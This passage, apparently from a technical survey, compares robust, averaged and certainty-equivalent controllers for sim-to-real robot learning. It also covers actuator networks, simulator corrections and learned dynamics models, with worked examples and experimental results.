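To see what averaging does, suppose *b* is 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and a random disturbance of variance 1 pushes the robot at every step. The average squared lean then settles at 1/(1 − (1.2 − *bk*)²).

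| Use of the estimate | Gain *k* | Average squared lean if *b* = 1 | If *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust *b* = 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| Average over both | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.62 |
| Guard against the worse one | 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Averaging gives more weight to the likely motor but still rules out every gain that is unstable for the unlikely one, because instability under even one model makes the average infinite. This protection depends on that infinite penalty. In the earlier friction example, a robot that fell lost only its reward, and the policy with the best average reward fell on more than a third of the floors.

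### The linear quadratic regulator

The standard problem for comparing the three approaches is the linear quadratic regulator, which extends the example to many states and commands:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad C(K,\theta)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big)$$

The parameters θ are the entries of *A* and *B*, and *w* is random noise. *Q* sets the price of deviations from zero, and *R* the price of effort. If θ is known, the best controller has the form *u* = *Kx*, with

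$$K(\theta)=-(B^\top PB+R)^{-1}B^\top PA$$

The matrix *P* solves a Riccati equation and determines the future cost of starting from each state. It is large for systems that are hard to stabilize. Since the equation can be solved exactly, any additional cost must come from errors in the estimated model.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, assume that engineers run *N* experiments with random commands and fit *A* and *B* by least squares. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate:

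$$G=\Big\{\theta:\;(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top N\hat F\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le16\big(d+\ln\tfrac2\delta\big)\Big\}$$

Here *d* is the number of unknown entries and F̂ is the estimated Fisher information from one experiment. With enough experiments, the set contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ. Its width shrinks as 1/√*N*, and it is narrowest in the parameter directions about which the experiments provide the most information.

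The certainty-equivalent controller is K(θ̂). The averaged controller minimizes the mean cost over a uniform distribution on the ellipsoid. The robust controller of Fujinami and colleagues minimizes the largest excess cost over the ellipsoid, where the excess cost for a model is the controller's cost minus the lowest cost achievable for that model. Robust control usually minimizes the largest cost itself, but the excess-cost version is easier to analyse.

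### Why the excess cost falls as 1/N

A cost curve is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the controller does little harm. For the trusting controller, the excess cost on the true system θ* is approximately

$$C(K(\hat\theta),\theta^*)-C(K(\theta^*),\theta^*)\approx\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$$

where *H* measures how sharply the cost curves upward. The estimation error shrinks as 1/√*N*, so its square shrinks as 1/*N*, and four times as much data cuts the excess cost to a quarter. The table gives the bounds without constant factors. The last column gives only the parts of each sample threshold that differ between methods.

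| Method | Leading term of excess cost | The bound holds once *N* exceeds a multiple of |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(*HF*⁻¹)/*N* | ‖*P*‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(*HF*⁻¹)/*N* | ‖*P*‖¹¹ max(1, ‖*B*‖)¹⁶ |
| Robust control | *d*‖*HF*⁻¹‖/*N* | the larger of ‖*P*‖⁴ and 1/*r*² |

Fujinami and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to this setting to show that no method can improve on the order of the first two terms. Averaging matches that order because the ellipsoid shrinks as data accumulate. The proof for averaging adds a penalty proportional to the variance of the randomized parameters, which also falls as 1/*N*. With a range fixed at ±10%, the penalty would not shrink.

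In the scalar system, treating the estimate as exact and averaging over the possible values of *b* give closer results as the range of *b* narrows. Suppose *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. Treating the midpoint as the true value gives *k* = 0.8, and averaging over the range gives about 0.775. If the range narrows to between 1.25 and 1.75, averaging gives about 0.793, so halving the width reduces the difference from 0.025 to 0.007.

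Ignoring constants, the robust bound is never smaller than the other two. The trace adds up the effects of errors in all *d* directions, while the robust bound multiplies the effect of the most harmful direction by *d*. A system with three states and three commands has 18 unknown entries, so *d* = 18. If all directions matter equally, the bounds agree, but if only one matters, the robust bound is 18 times as large. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control really is less efficient in this way, but they have no proof because the result for robust control is only an upper bound. That bound still improves on earlier analyses, in which the excess cost fell only as 1/√*N*.

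### Why caution helps when data are scarce

The 1/*N* argument assumes that the controller stabilizes the real system. Fujinami and colleagues give an example in which a small estimation error prevents this. The true system is *x*ₜ₊₁ = 1.05*x*ₜ + *u*ₜ plus noise, and the objective penalizes effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviation. If the growth factor is estimated as 1.01 instead of 1.05, the resulting gain is 0.0424. The deviation then grows by a factor of 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 per step, doubling in about 92 steps. An error of 4% is enough because, with such a heavy penalty on effort, the optimal controller pushes back only slightly harder than the estimated growth requires.

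Robust control avoids this failure if its confidence set includes the true value, because it minimizes the worst-case cost, which is infinite for any gain that leaves a model in the set unstable. The quantity *r* in the table is the radius of a region around the true parameters. Any set of models within this region includes one whose optimal controller stabilizes all the others, so a larger *r* means that the system allows more uncertainty. A general theorem guarantees only *r* = 2 × 10⁻¹³ for this system, but a direct calculation gives 0.75.

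The sample thresholds are sufficient for the proofs, but nothing shows that they are necessary. For this system ‖*P*‖ is about 112, so the factors in the table are about 10⁸ for robust control, 3 × 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence and 4 × 10²² for averaging. All three are far too high for a single unknown parameter. By a rough calculation, if the commands and disturbances both have variance 1, about 30 ten-step experiments would make the certainty-equivalent controller stable 97% of the time.

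Robust control's lower threshold supports using it when data are scarce, although comparing upper bounds cannot prove that it needs less data. The theoretical threshold for averaging is higher than that for certainty equivalence, but Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that averaging's true data requirement lies between those of robust control and certainty equivalence. They cannot yet rule out that a controller designed for average performance over a wide set of models does well on most of them but very badly on those near the true one.

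Their results agree with the conjecture. Over 500 repetitions on a system with three slightly unstable states, averaging and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, averaging improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. However, the robust controller guarded against only 30 models sampled from an 18-dimensional ellipsoid, so the comparison may not hold for exact worst-case design.

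A second test used a simulated pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity. With little data, a planner that averaged over 15 sampled models did better than one that relied on a single estimate. Using only the estimate could lead the planner to underestimate the effort needed to keep the pendulum up. This test did not include robust control.

### Computing the averaged controller

Averaging also has a practical advantage, because gradient descent can search for the controller and the same procedure extends to nonlinear simulators. The guarantees for this search are narrow. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* that gradient descent finds the best averaged controller for a sample of models if the models are similar enough. Even for the easiest systems, the proof requires the models' matrices to differ by at most two millionths.

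Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, draw new models at every gradient step, as robot training programs usually do. They prove that this method also converges, under a similarly strict limit. In their experiments, drawing new models produced better and more consistent controllers than training on a fixed sample with the same amount of computation.

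For some sets of models, no controller without memory performs well on average. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example *x*ₜ₊₁ = *ax*ₜ + *u*ₜ, where *a* is either 1.1 or −1.1. No single gain stabilizes both systems, but the rule *u*ₜ = −0.21*x*ₜ₋₁ does, because the state keeps its sign when *a* is positive and tends to switch sign when *a* is negative, so the previous state carries information about *a*. The adaptive policies described earlier use the same kind of information.

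### Should engineers measure more or randomize more?

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the value of taking more measurements with that of widening the training range. A second simulator stood in for the real robot. Its pendulum had a hidden mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5, while the engineers' initial guess was 1.0 for both, so its rotational inertia was 4.5 times what they expected.

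The program made 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 measurement rollouts with random motor torques and fitted the mass and length to the noisy data. It then trained a policy with both parameters varied by 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% around the estimate. It repeated the training ten times for each of the 25 combinations. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Measurement rollouts | Parameters used in training | Average return |
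|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | Everything from 0.3 to 3.0, which includes the truth | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate | About −420 |
| 10 | Estimate | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate | −337 |

Ten rollouts were enough for almost all of the improvement. Once any measurements were available, widening the range around the estimate lowered the return. A range of 20% reduced it by 18 to 35 points, and a range of 50% reduced it by 165 to 198.

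The policy trained on the widest range performed poorly even though that range included the true parameters. The largest rotational inertia in the range is 1,000 times the smallest, and a policy trained to control all of these pendulums is mediocre on each. Too little training may also explain part of the poor performance, since every policy got the same 75,000 steps. Rizvi and Tomar did not test a policy that infers the parameters as it runs, which might have made better use of the wide range.

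The average error of the estimates fell only from 1.12 to 0.64 after 50 rollouts, partly because sensor noise biased the fit, but the policies performed about as well as they did after ten rollouts. The remaining error was probably mostly in combinations of mass and length that have little effect on the best control.

Differences between the experiments may explain why this result doesn't match the advantage of averaging that Fujinami and colleagues found. In their experiments, a small error could make the system unstable, and the range shrank as data accumulated. Rizvi and Tomar's ranges were fixed percentages, and their policies apparently tolerated moderate errors in the estimate. Randomization also helped more when the initial guess was worse. With no measurements and a pendulum whose hidden mass was 2.5 and hidden length 2.0, a wider range significantly raised the return.

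The most important condition is that the simulator could represent the hidden pendulum exactly, so fitting could in principle remove the whole gap. The simulator could not represent the lagging motor described earlier, and in that case training over a range around the estimate can keep the policy from relying on one wrong model. Rizvi and Tomar use this difference to explain why two earlier studies found less benefit in matching the dynamics precisely. They recommend measuring whatever can be identified and randomizing over the remaining uncertainty.

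### Fitting the range to real data

Engineers can also fit the randomization distribution itself. SimOpt, a method from Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current distribution of simulators.
2. Run it a few times on the real robot.
3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulators and measure how far each motion is from the real one.
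4. Shift the distribution towards the parameters that gave the closest match, but limit the KL divergence from the old distribution.

The limit in step 4 keeps the new simulators close to those the policy trained on. Moving a distribution can work better than widening it. In a simulated drawer-opening task, training succeeded when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm but failed at 10 cm. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and reached a cabinet 15 cm away in three rounds and one 22 cm away in five.

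A real robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. After two rounds of three real attempts each, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. A second arm opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round. Chebotar and colleagues did not compare these policies on hardware with policies trained on a single fitted estimate, so it is unclear how much the distribution's width contributed to the results.

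SimOpt needs no reward measurements from the real robot. BayRn, from Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, uses only the real return and ignores how well the motions match:

$$\phi^*=\arg\max_\phi J_{\text{real}}\big(\pi_\phi\big),\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\nu_\phi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

The settings φ are the means and variances of the randomized parameters. The program trains a policy for each of several random settings, usually 5 to 10, and tests each policy on the robot. It then fits a statistical model of how return depends on φ, uses the model to choose the next settings, and repeats. In Muratore and colleagues' tests, the method transferred policies to a real pendulum and to an arm that swings a ball into a cup.

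BayRn can choose physically wrong parameters if they lead to a good policy, which is useful when the simulator omits a physical effect. It also avoids a weakness of SimOpt, whose policy may move the robot too little to reveal errors in the parameters. But for each new parameter setting, BayRn must train another policy and run it on the robot, which is risky.

*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) avoids repeated trials by using a fixed recording. For each recorded state, it runs the recorded commands in many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, then adjusts the means and variances of the parameters to make the real next states as likely as possible.

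Minimizing the average squared error instead would reduce the distribution to a point. An average can never be lower than its smallest member, so the best choice is to give all the probability to the single best-fitting simulator. Likelihood also penalizes overconfidence. In one dimension, if the predictions have variance *v* and mean squared error *e*², the fit minimizes

$$\ln v+\frac{e^2}{v}$$

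which gives *v* = *e*². In DROPO, *v* is the spread caused by the varied parameters plus a setting ε for sensor noise. The parameters therefore account for whatever error exceeds ε. If ε is too low, the method treats noise as variation in the physics, and if it is too high, the distribution shrinks to a point.

Tiboni and colleagues tested DROPO in simulation by setting the torso mass of a one-legged hopper 1 kg too low and letting the method adjust only the other three masses. No values of those three masses could reproduce the data, so DROPO shifted the means of their distributions and gave them standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 kg. The resulting policies did almost as well as policies trained with the correct masses, and much better than those from DROID, which had converged to single values.

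The hardware results are weaker evidence for fitting a spread. When an arm hit a puck towards a target, DROPO and DROID did equally well, and both beat uniform ranges. The robot could not correct its shot, so training on varied dynamics was less useful. When an arm pushed an unbalanced box, DROPO did best, getting the box as close as 2 cm to the target. But its fitted standard deviations for mass and friction were below 1% of their means, so its advantage probably came from better central estimates.

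### What a fitted range does and does not measure

The 2025 guarantees of Fickinger and colleagues cover this kind of offline fit. They write it as

$$\max_\phi\sum_i\ln\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\big]$$

and prove that, as the data grow, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters with zero variance. The real robot must be one of the possible simulators, the parameters must lie within known bounds, and the data must distinguish the true parameters from every alternative distribution. The recorded transitions must also be sufficiently probable under all the candidate distributions. An extra smoothness condition strengthens the result from convergence in probability to almost sure convergence, meaning that the fit converges with probability 1. The theorems give no rate, so engineers cannot use them to decide how long to record.

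If the data do not distinguish all the parameters, fitting only narrows the choice to a set of distributions that explain the recording equally well. For the foot that never slips, a narrow distribution around a friction coefficient of 1.2 may fit exactly as well as a wide one from 0.6 to 1.2. The likelihood therefore gives no reason to choose the wide one, even though the engineers don't know the true value.

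A fitted spread therefore measures variation and misfit, while a confidence set measures uncertainty about the parameter values, so one can be narrow when the other is wide. A Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of each parameter value given the data, also measures this uncertainty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends using it to set both the centre and the spread of the training range. However, a posterior can be badly wrong when the simulator is wrong. In Tiboni and colleagues' box test, one version of the BayesSim method placed the box's centre of mass more than 20 cm away in each direction, well outside the box.

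### When to trust, guard or average

Trusting the estimate is reasonable when the simulator has the right form, the parameters stay constant and moderate estimation errors do little harm. Engineers can check the effect of such errors by running the trained policy in simulators drawn from the confidence set. If the policy's return barely falls, averaging over those simulators would help little.

The check is especially important for robots that can fall, because their cost functions are not smooth like that of the linear quadratic regulator. In the friction example, a policy trained on the estimate alone makes the robot walk at 1.6 m/s, and the robot falls if the estimated friction is even slightly too high. Averaging over the narrower range lowered the speed to 1.4 m/s. Four times as much data would halve that range and allow 1.5 m/s. The lost speed shrinks only as 1/√*N*, which is slower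 than the linear theory suggests.

Training against the worst model in the confidence set makes the most sense when data are scarce, a failure would be expensive and the model is simple enough to solve. For a complex simulator, averaging over the set is easier, and the range of models should shrink as measurements accumulate. If a few more recordings are cheap and safe, Rizvi and Tomar's results suggest making them before widening any range.

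When the real parameters vary, training on a range of values is appropriate no matter how much data the engineers have. In a simulated version of the box test, the mass, friction and centre of mass changed between attempts, and even policies trained on randomly chosen uniform ranges outperformed those trained on DROID's single estimate. *Physical AI* advises redrawing parameters as often as they vary in reality. For the 15 kg robot, a constant but uncertain motor strength needs one draw per episode, while a load that the robot picks up as it walks should also change during the episode.

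## Correcting for physics the simulator leaves out

Better estimates and wider training ranges help only if some setting of the simulator makes it behave much like the real robot. When the simulator omits an effect, engineers have to change the simulator itself. The change can be as small as one extra equation or as large as a neural network that replaces the whole simulation.

### What simulators omit and how robots fail

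Contact is among the hardest things to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real materials deform under pressure and that friction changes with sliding speed, while simulators use point contacts and simplified friction to save time. For example, a real foot might be able to push sideways with 0.8 times its load before it slips, but only 0.6 times once it is sliding. A policy that pushes with 0.7 times the load is safe until a bump starts a slip, and then the foot keeps sliding. A simulator with a single friction coefficient can't reproduce this, because at 0.8 the foot would soon grip again and at 0.6 it would never grip. Contact errors make grippers drop objects. Bao and colleagues warn that in walking robots, even small errors in friction, stiffness or ground shape change the forces on the feet and the timing of the steps, which can destabilize a working gait.

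A motor's torque is proportional to its current *i*, which Bao and colleagues describe by

$$\frac{di}{dt}=\frac{1}{L}\big(v-Ri-k_e\omega\big)$$

Here *v* is the applied voltage, *R* and *L* are the resistance and inductance of the windings, and ω is the motor's speed. The inductance delays the torque, which is one cause of the lag described earlier. The term *k*ₑω is the voltage that the spinning motor generates against the supply, so a fast motor has less voltage left for producing torque. A simulator with a fixed torque limit omits this effect. Policies trained in it command torque at high speed that the real motor cannot deliver, and the robot's legs fall behind the commanded motion.

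A drop in battery voltage further reduces the torque a motor can produce at speed. Suppose a motor has 33 volts available and generates an opposing 25 volts at running speed, which leaves 8 volts to drive the current. If the battery's voltage drops by 10%, less than 5 volts remain, and the maximum torque at that speed falls by about 40%. Simulators rarely model the battery because its voltage depends on load, temperature and age.

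Gear backlash and bending links cause position errors. Backlash is play between gear teeth, so when a motor reverses, it turns slightly before the joint follows. With half a degree of play in the knee, a foot 30 cm below it can move 2.6 mm while the motor stands still. Small balancing corrections have no effect until the teeth meet, and the joint may jitter. Real links also bend and vibrate under load, so the foot is not exactly where the joint angles indicate.

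Communication delays make a robot act on old readings. If its body is rotating at 5 radians per second, an orientation reading 20 milliseconds old is wrong by 0.1 radians, or almost 6 degrees. The resulting correction can come too late or push the wrong way. Lost messages can also slow or freeze the robot by triggering safety routines that the policy never encountered in training.

Simulators also leave out some sensor errors, which correcting the dynamics does not remove. Real cameras produce lens flare and distort fast motion, and depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects. Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size, but real sensor noise varies with temperature, movement and lighting and can persist from one reading to the next. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many engineers use depth images instead of colour images because simulated depth images are closer to real ones.

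### Adding a missing equation

When engineers know which physics is missing, they can often write it into the simulator. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, did this for a 36.5 kg four-legged robot built for sprinting. Simple motor models count only the voltage *v*_q that acts along the torque-producing current. A motor spinning under load also needs a voltage *v*_d at right angles to it, and the supply has to cover both:

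$$v_d^2+v_q^2\le v_{\max}^2$$

If *v*_max is 33 volts and *v*_d is 15, only about 29 volts remain for *v*_q, which is nearly the same loss as the sagging battery causes. Tao and colleagues also reduced the simulated torque at high current, where the magnetic material in a real motor saturates.

Tao and colleagues tested the policies in a second simulator. The policy trained with the full motor model reached 12.4 m/s, compared with 11.7 m/s when the model left out the voltage term *v*_d and 11.0 m/s when the torque limit did not depend on speed. The real robot reached 11.65 m/s outdoors and ran 100 metres in 11.67 seconds, which is very good transfer. However, they report no hardware speeds for the policies trained with simpler motor models, so it is unknown how much *v*_d contributes on the real robot.

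Simulators can also leave out part of the leg's mechanism. In some robots, the knee motor sits near the hip and drives the knee through a rod, so the motor turns when either joint moves. Simulators often model this as a motor at the knee. If each motor has inertia *J*, swinging the real hip with the knee held at a fixed angle turns both motors, which together add 2*J* to the inertia at the hip. The simplified model adds only *J* and omits the coupling between the joints.

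In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) restored these terms and the inertia of the rods. The error in simulated joint positions fell by 81% for a leg moving in the air. When the robot walked in circles, the gap between simulated and real motion fell from 17.3% to 9.9% of the commanded motion. The remaining gap presumably includes contact errors, which the correction does not address.

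### Actuator networks

Some actuators have no equation accurate enough for training. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, and Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, found an existing model of them inadequate. They kept the ordinary equations for the body and the ground and trained a neural network to predict the torque that each command produces. This actuator network covers the springs, the software delays and the motor's built-in controller. It learns by minimizing

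$$\sum_t\big\|\tau_t-f_\theta(h_t)\big\|^2$$

where τₜ is the measured torque and *hₜ* is a short history of the joint's motion and commands. The history matters because the torque of a lagging motor depends on earlier commands. During policy training, the network calculates the torques and the simulator calculates the resulting motion.

With a network for each of the 12 joints, the simulation still ran about a thousand times faster than real time. The policy trained in it beat ANYmal's speed record by 25%, and its average speed differed from the commanded speed by 2.2% on the robot and about 1.1% in simulation. The networks can be as small as the three layers of 64 units that *Isaac Sim-to-Real* used for the Unitree Go1.

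ANYmal can measure the torque at its joints, but many robots cannot. Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, worked with an arm whose tendons are pulled by air-filled artificial muscles. They recorded only commands and joint angles, during 2,500 random two-second movements, or about 1.4 hours. Their network predicts a torque from the recent angles and commands, and the simulator applies that torque for one step. The loss compares the simulated angle q̂ with the recorded angle *q*:

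$$\big\|\hat q_{t+1}-q_{t+1}\big\|^2,\qquad e_q=\Delta t^2M^{-1}e_\tau$$

The equation on the right shows how a torque error *e*_τ becomes a position error *e*_q, where Δ*t* is the time step and *M* contains the arm's inertias. A joint with a hundredth of the inertia moves a hundred times as far for the same torque error. The position loss therefore makes the network most accurate where torque errors affect the motion most. In one-second replays, this network's errors were 32% lower than those of a network trained on torques calculated from the same recordings.

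A physical model of the muscles and tendons with 37 fitted parameters was much less accurate than the network. Policies trained with the network reached target positions, caught a ball in a cup and returned table tennis balls on the real arm without further training. For the reaching task, 33 minutes of recordings worked as well as the full set.

A network helps less when the ordinary equations are nearly right. For the geared motor that Kovalev and colleagues tested, the average position error was 8.73 milliradians with a three-parameter fit and 7.54 with a network of about 1,200 parameters. Choosing the torque freely at every step reduced the error to 2.86, so both models missed part of the motor's behaviour. The network received no history, which limited its ability to represent lag.

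### Correcting the simulator's predictions

Actuator networks correct only the torques at the joints. A residual model can correct any part of the simulated motion, because it adds a learned term *g* to the simulator's prediction of the next state:

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+g_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

The network receives the state and action and learns to minimize the squared difference between the corrected prediction and the recorded next state. The recordings must include the robot's full state, including the position and speed of its body, which often requires external cameras. Aljalbout and colleagues describe several early versions. Golemo and colleagues trained a network with memory on the differences between simulated and real motion. Bauersfeld and colleagues added a network to an aerodynamic model of a fast drone to correct forces and torques instead of states.

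A residual model can improve predictions and still produce a worse policy. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared several corrections for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 23 controlled joints. A second simulator stood in for the real robot. The researchers first replayed the second simulator's recorded motions in the training simulator, then continued training the policy with each correction and tested it in the second simulator.

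| Correction | Posture error after 1 s (mm) | Posture and location error after 1 s (mm) | Success on hard motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 80.8 | 100% |
| Fitted parameters | 41.5 | 77.6 | 100% |
| Added to the predicted state | 21.5 | 68.1 | 67% |
| Added to the commands | 22.9 | 37.9 | 100% |

The correction to the predicted state reproduced the robot's posture best, but the body drifted, and the retrained policy failed a third of the hard motions that the original policy could perform. Gao and colleagues blame overfitting, with errors that grow as the simulation continues. Another possible cause is that the learned correction doesn't have to obey physics. For example, it could place a foot slightly inside the floor, and the simulator would then push the foot out with a large force.

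### Correcting the commands

The correction that did better in this comparison changes the command before the simulator applies it:

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The simulator still calculates every contact and movement, so the result obeys its physics. The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy in the ordinary simulator and record its motion on the real robot.
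2. Start the simulator from recorded states, replay the recorded commands, and train the correction Δ by reinforcement learning. Its reward is higher when the simulated motion matches the recording and when the correction is small.
3. Freeze the correction and continue training the policy in the corrected simulator.
4. Run the new policy on the robot without the correction.

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, Δ learns to weaken the simulated leg commands, and the policy learns to jump with weak legs. Applying Δ on the real robot would weaken the legs twice, because its motors are already weak.

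On hardware, Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings, because correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded movements, and the vigorous motions overheated the motors and broke two robots. The average error in body position fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a one-legged pose that was not in the recordings. They compared the corrected policy only with the uncorrected one, so the hardware results don't show whether fitted parameters would have done as well.

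A command correction can make a simulated leg weaker or slower, but it cannot make the simulated floor slippery. If the floor is wrong, the network may reproduce the recording by correcting for a motor error that the real robot doesn't have. *QuadVerse* (2026) reduces this risk by calibrating the terrain first, then using about ten minutes of walking to learn the correction on the calibrated terrain. It also limits the size of the correction, so the network can't make extreme changes in situations missing from its training data.

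A command correction changes only when the policy issues a new command. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* also tests a torque correction that updates 1,000 times a second, so it can represent faster motor effects. The torque correction uses a small network with hidden layers of eight and four units, which takes the last three joint positions and velocities as input.

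For a single motor, correcting commands may be about as accurate as learning torques. In tests by Kovalev and colleagues, a command correction had an error of 7.17 milliradians, compared with 7.54 for a torque network. But the command correction took 46 minutes to train instead of two, because it learned by trial and error while the torque network could use the simulator's derivatives.

### Replacing the simulator with a learned model

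A learned dynamics model predicts the robot's next state without any physics equations, and the policy trains on its predictions. Li (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained policies in such a model using only recorded data and no physics simulator. *Beyond Domain Randomization* uses a simulator first, so that the model starts with a general knowledge of walking and needs real data only for the new conditions. In that paper, Dai and colleagues follow four steps:

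1. Train the policy and the dynamics model together in a randomized simulator.
2. Run 20 different policies on the robot in the new conditions, for about 30 minutes in total.
3. Continue training the dynamics model on these recordings.
4. Freeze the model and continue training the original policy inside it, in stretches of two seconds.

The model receives the last 16 steps of the body's turning rate, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, and the commands. It predicts the next values and uses each prediction as input for the following one. Its loss covers *K* steps:

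$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\hat x_{t+k}-x_{t+k}\big\|^2$$

where *x* is the recorded state and x̂ the prediction. This penalizes small errors that would build up over a longer stretch. A separate encoder infers a summary of the current dynamics from recent motion, which plays a similar role to the vector in rapid motor adaptation.

The reward also depends on quantities that the real robot doesn't measure, such as its forward speed. A second part of the model, which learns in the simulator and then stays fixed, predicts these, so real data never correct it directly. In tests where the true values were available, the model's predicted returns for whole episodes had a correlation with the true returns of 0.85 under load and 0.88 on a slippery floor.

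### How policies exploit a learned model

Policies can exploit errors in a learned model just as they exploit errors in a simulator, and these errors can be large for movements missing from the model's training data. For example, Dai and colleagues trained a model on data from a single well-trained policy. Such recordings of good walking contain little information about how a robot falls, and the model predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in the physics simulator.

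More varied recordings lead to a better retrained policy. Dai and colleagues fixed the amount of data at 40,000 steps and varied the number of policies used to collect it. The retrained policy scored 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50 and 0.90 with data from 320, on a scale where higher is better.

An uncertainty penalty limits exploitation during training. It resembles SPiDR's penalty on disagreement among simulators, but here the disagreement σ is between several networks trained on the same data, which tend to differ where data are scarce. The program subtracts it from the reward:

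$$r=r_{\text{task}}-c\,\sigma$$

Suppose the reward is the predicted speed. The training data covers the current gait well and a slightly faster gait less well. A wild lunge has the highest average prediction only because some networks greatly overestimate its speed.

| Movement | Average predicted speed | Disagreement σ | Reward, c = 0 | Reward, c = 1 | Reward, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
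| Current gait | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Faster gait | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Wild lunge | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −3.00 |

Without a penalty, the policy learns to lunge. With a moderate penalty, it learns the faster gait, and with a very strong penalty, it doesn't change.

Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. On a slippery floor, the retrained policy succeeded in 93.6% of trials with *c* = 1, in 77.6% without a penalty and in 60.4% with *c* = 10. Under a heavy load, the penalty mattered less, with success rates of 97.0%, 94.4% and 83.4% in the same order. The length of the imagined walks mattered even more. When they lasted 20 seconds instead of two, prediction errors accumulated and success on the slippery floor fell to 12.6%.

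Schneider and colleagues used an uncertainty penalty and random switching among five actuator networks. Removing the penalty reduced success at table tennis but had mixed effects on the two other tasks, probably because 1.4 hours of data left little uncertainty. Using five networks instead of one helped more when there was less data.

Like SPiDR's penalty, this one misses mistakes that all the predictions share. If a motor weakens as it heats up but every recording was short, all the networks will predict that it is still strong after an hour of walking.

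### A biped under load and on oil

Dai and colleagues compared their learned model with four alternatives on a 19 kg two-legged robot with small, pointed feet. The robot had to walk either with a 15 kg load or on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

The narrow randomization range included loads up to 3 kg and friction from 0.4 to 1.2, so it excluded both test conditions. The wide range went up to 20 kg and down to a friction coefficient of 0.05. Rapid motor adaptation also used the wide range. For identification, the researchers fitted load and friction to the same data the learned model received, then trained a policy with the fitted values. Each policy followed 100 randomly chosen speed commands for ten seconds each, and the table gives averages over three training runs.

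| Method | Simulated success, 15 kg load | Simulated success, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Identification | 96% | 0% |
| Learned dynamics | 97% | 99% |

The learned model did best in both conditions, but the table makes some of the differences look larger than they were. The widely randomized policy stayed stable but walked in a deep crouch, on its knees. Dai and colleagues scored this as zero because the task required upright walking. The policy was strikingly conservative, though it might still have worked for a robot that only had to deliver its load.

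Under load, identification succeeded about as often as the learned model, which is unsurprising because the simulator already has a parameter for extra mass. The learned model was more accurate, with an average speed error of 0.24 m/s, compared with 0.32 m/s for identification.

Friction is also a simulator parameter, but the fit estimated it at 0.89 instead of the correct 0.25, possibly because the recordings contained too little slipping. A policy trained with that value learns to rely on good grip and fails on a slippery floor. The zero therefore reflects identification error more than missing physics. Dai and colleagues did not separate the two explanations by testing a policy trained with the correct friction.

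Rapid motor adaptation performed nearly as well as the learned model on the slippery floor, without using any data from that floor. It was unreliable under load, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points in success rate between training runs.

All these scores come from simulation. The policies first trained in one physics simulator, and a second simulator supplied both the adaptation data and the tests. The only physics missing from training was whatever differed between the two simulators, so the comparison provides little evidence about backlash, heat or other effects that both simulators leave out.

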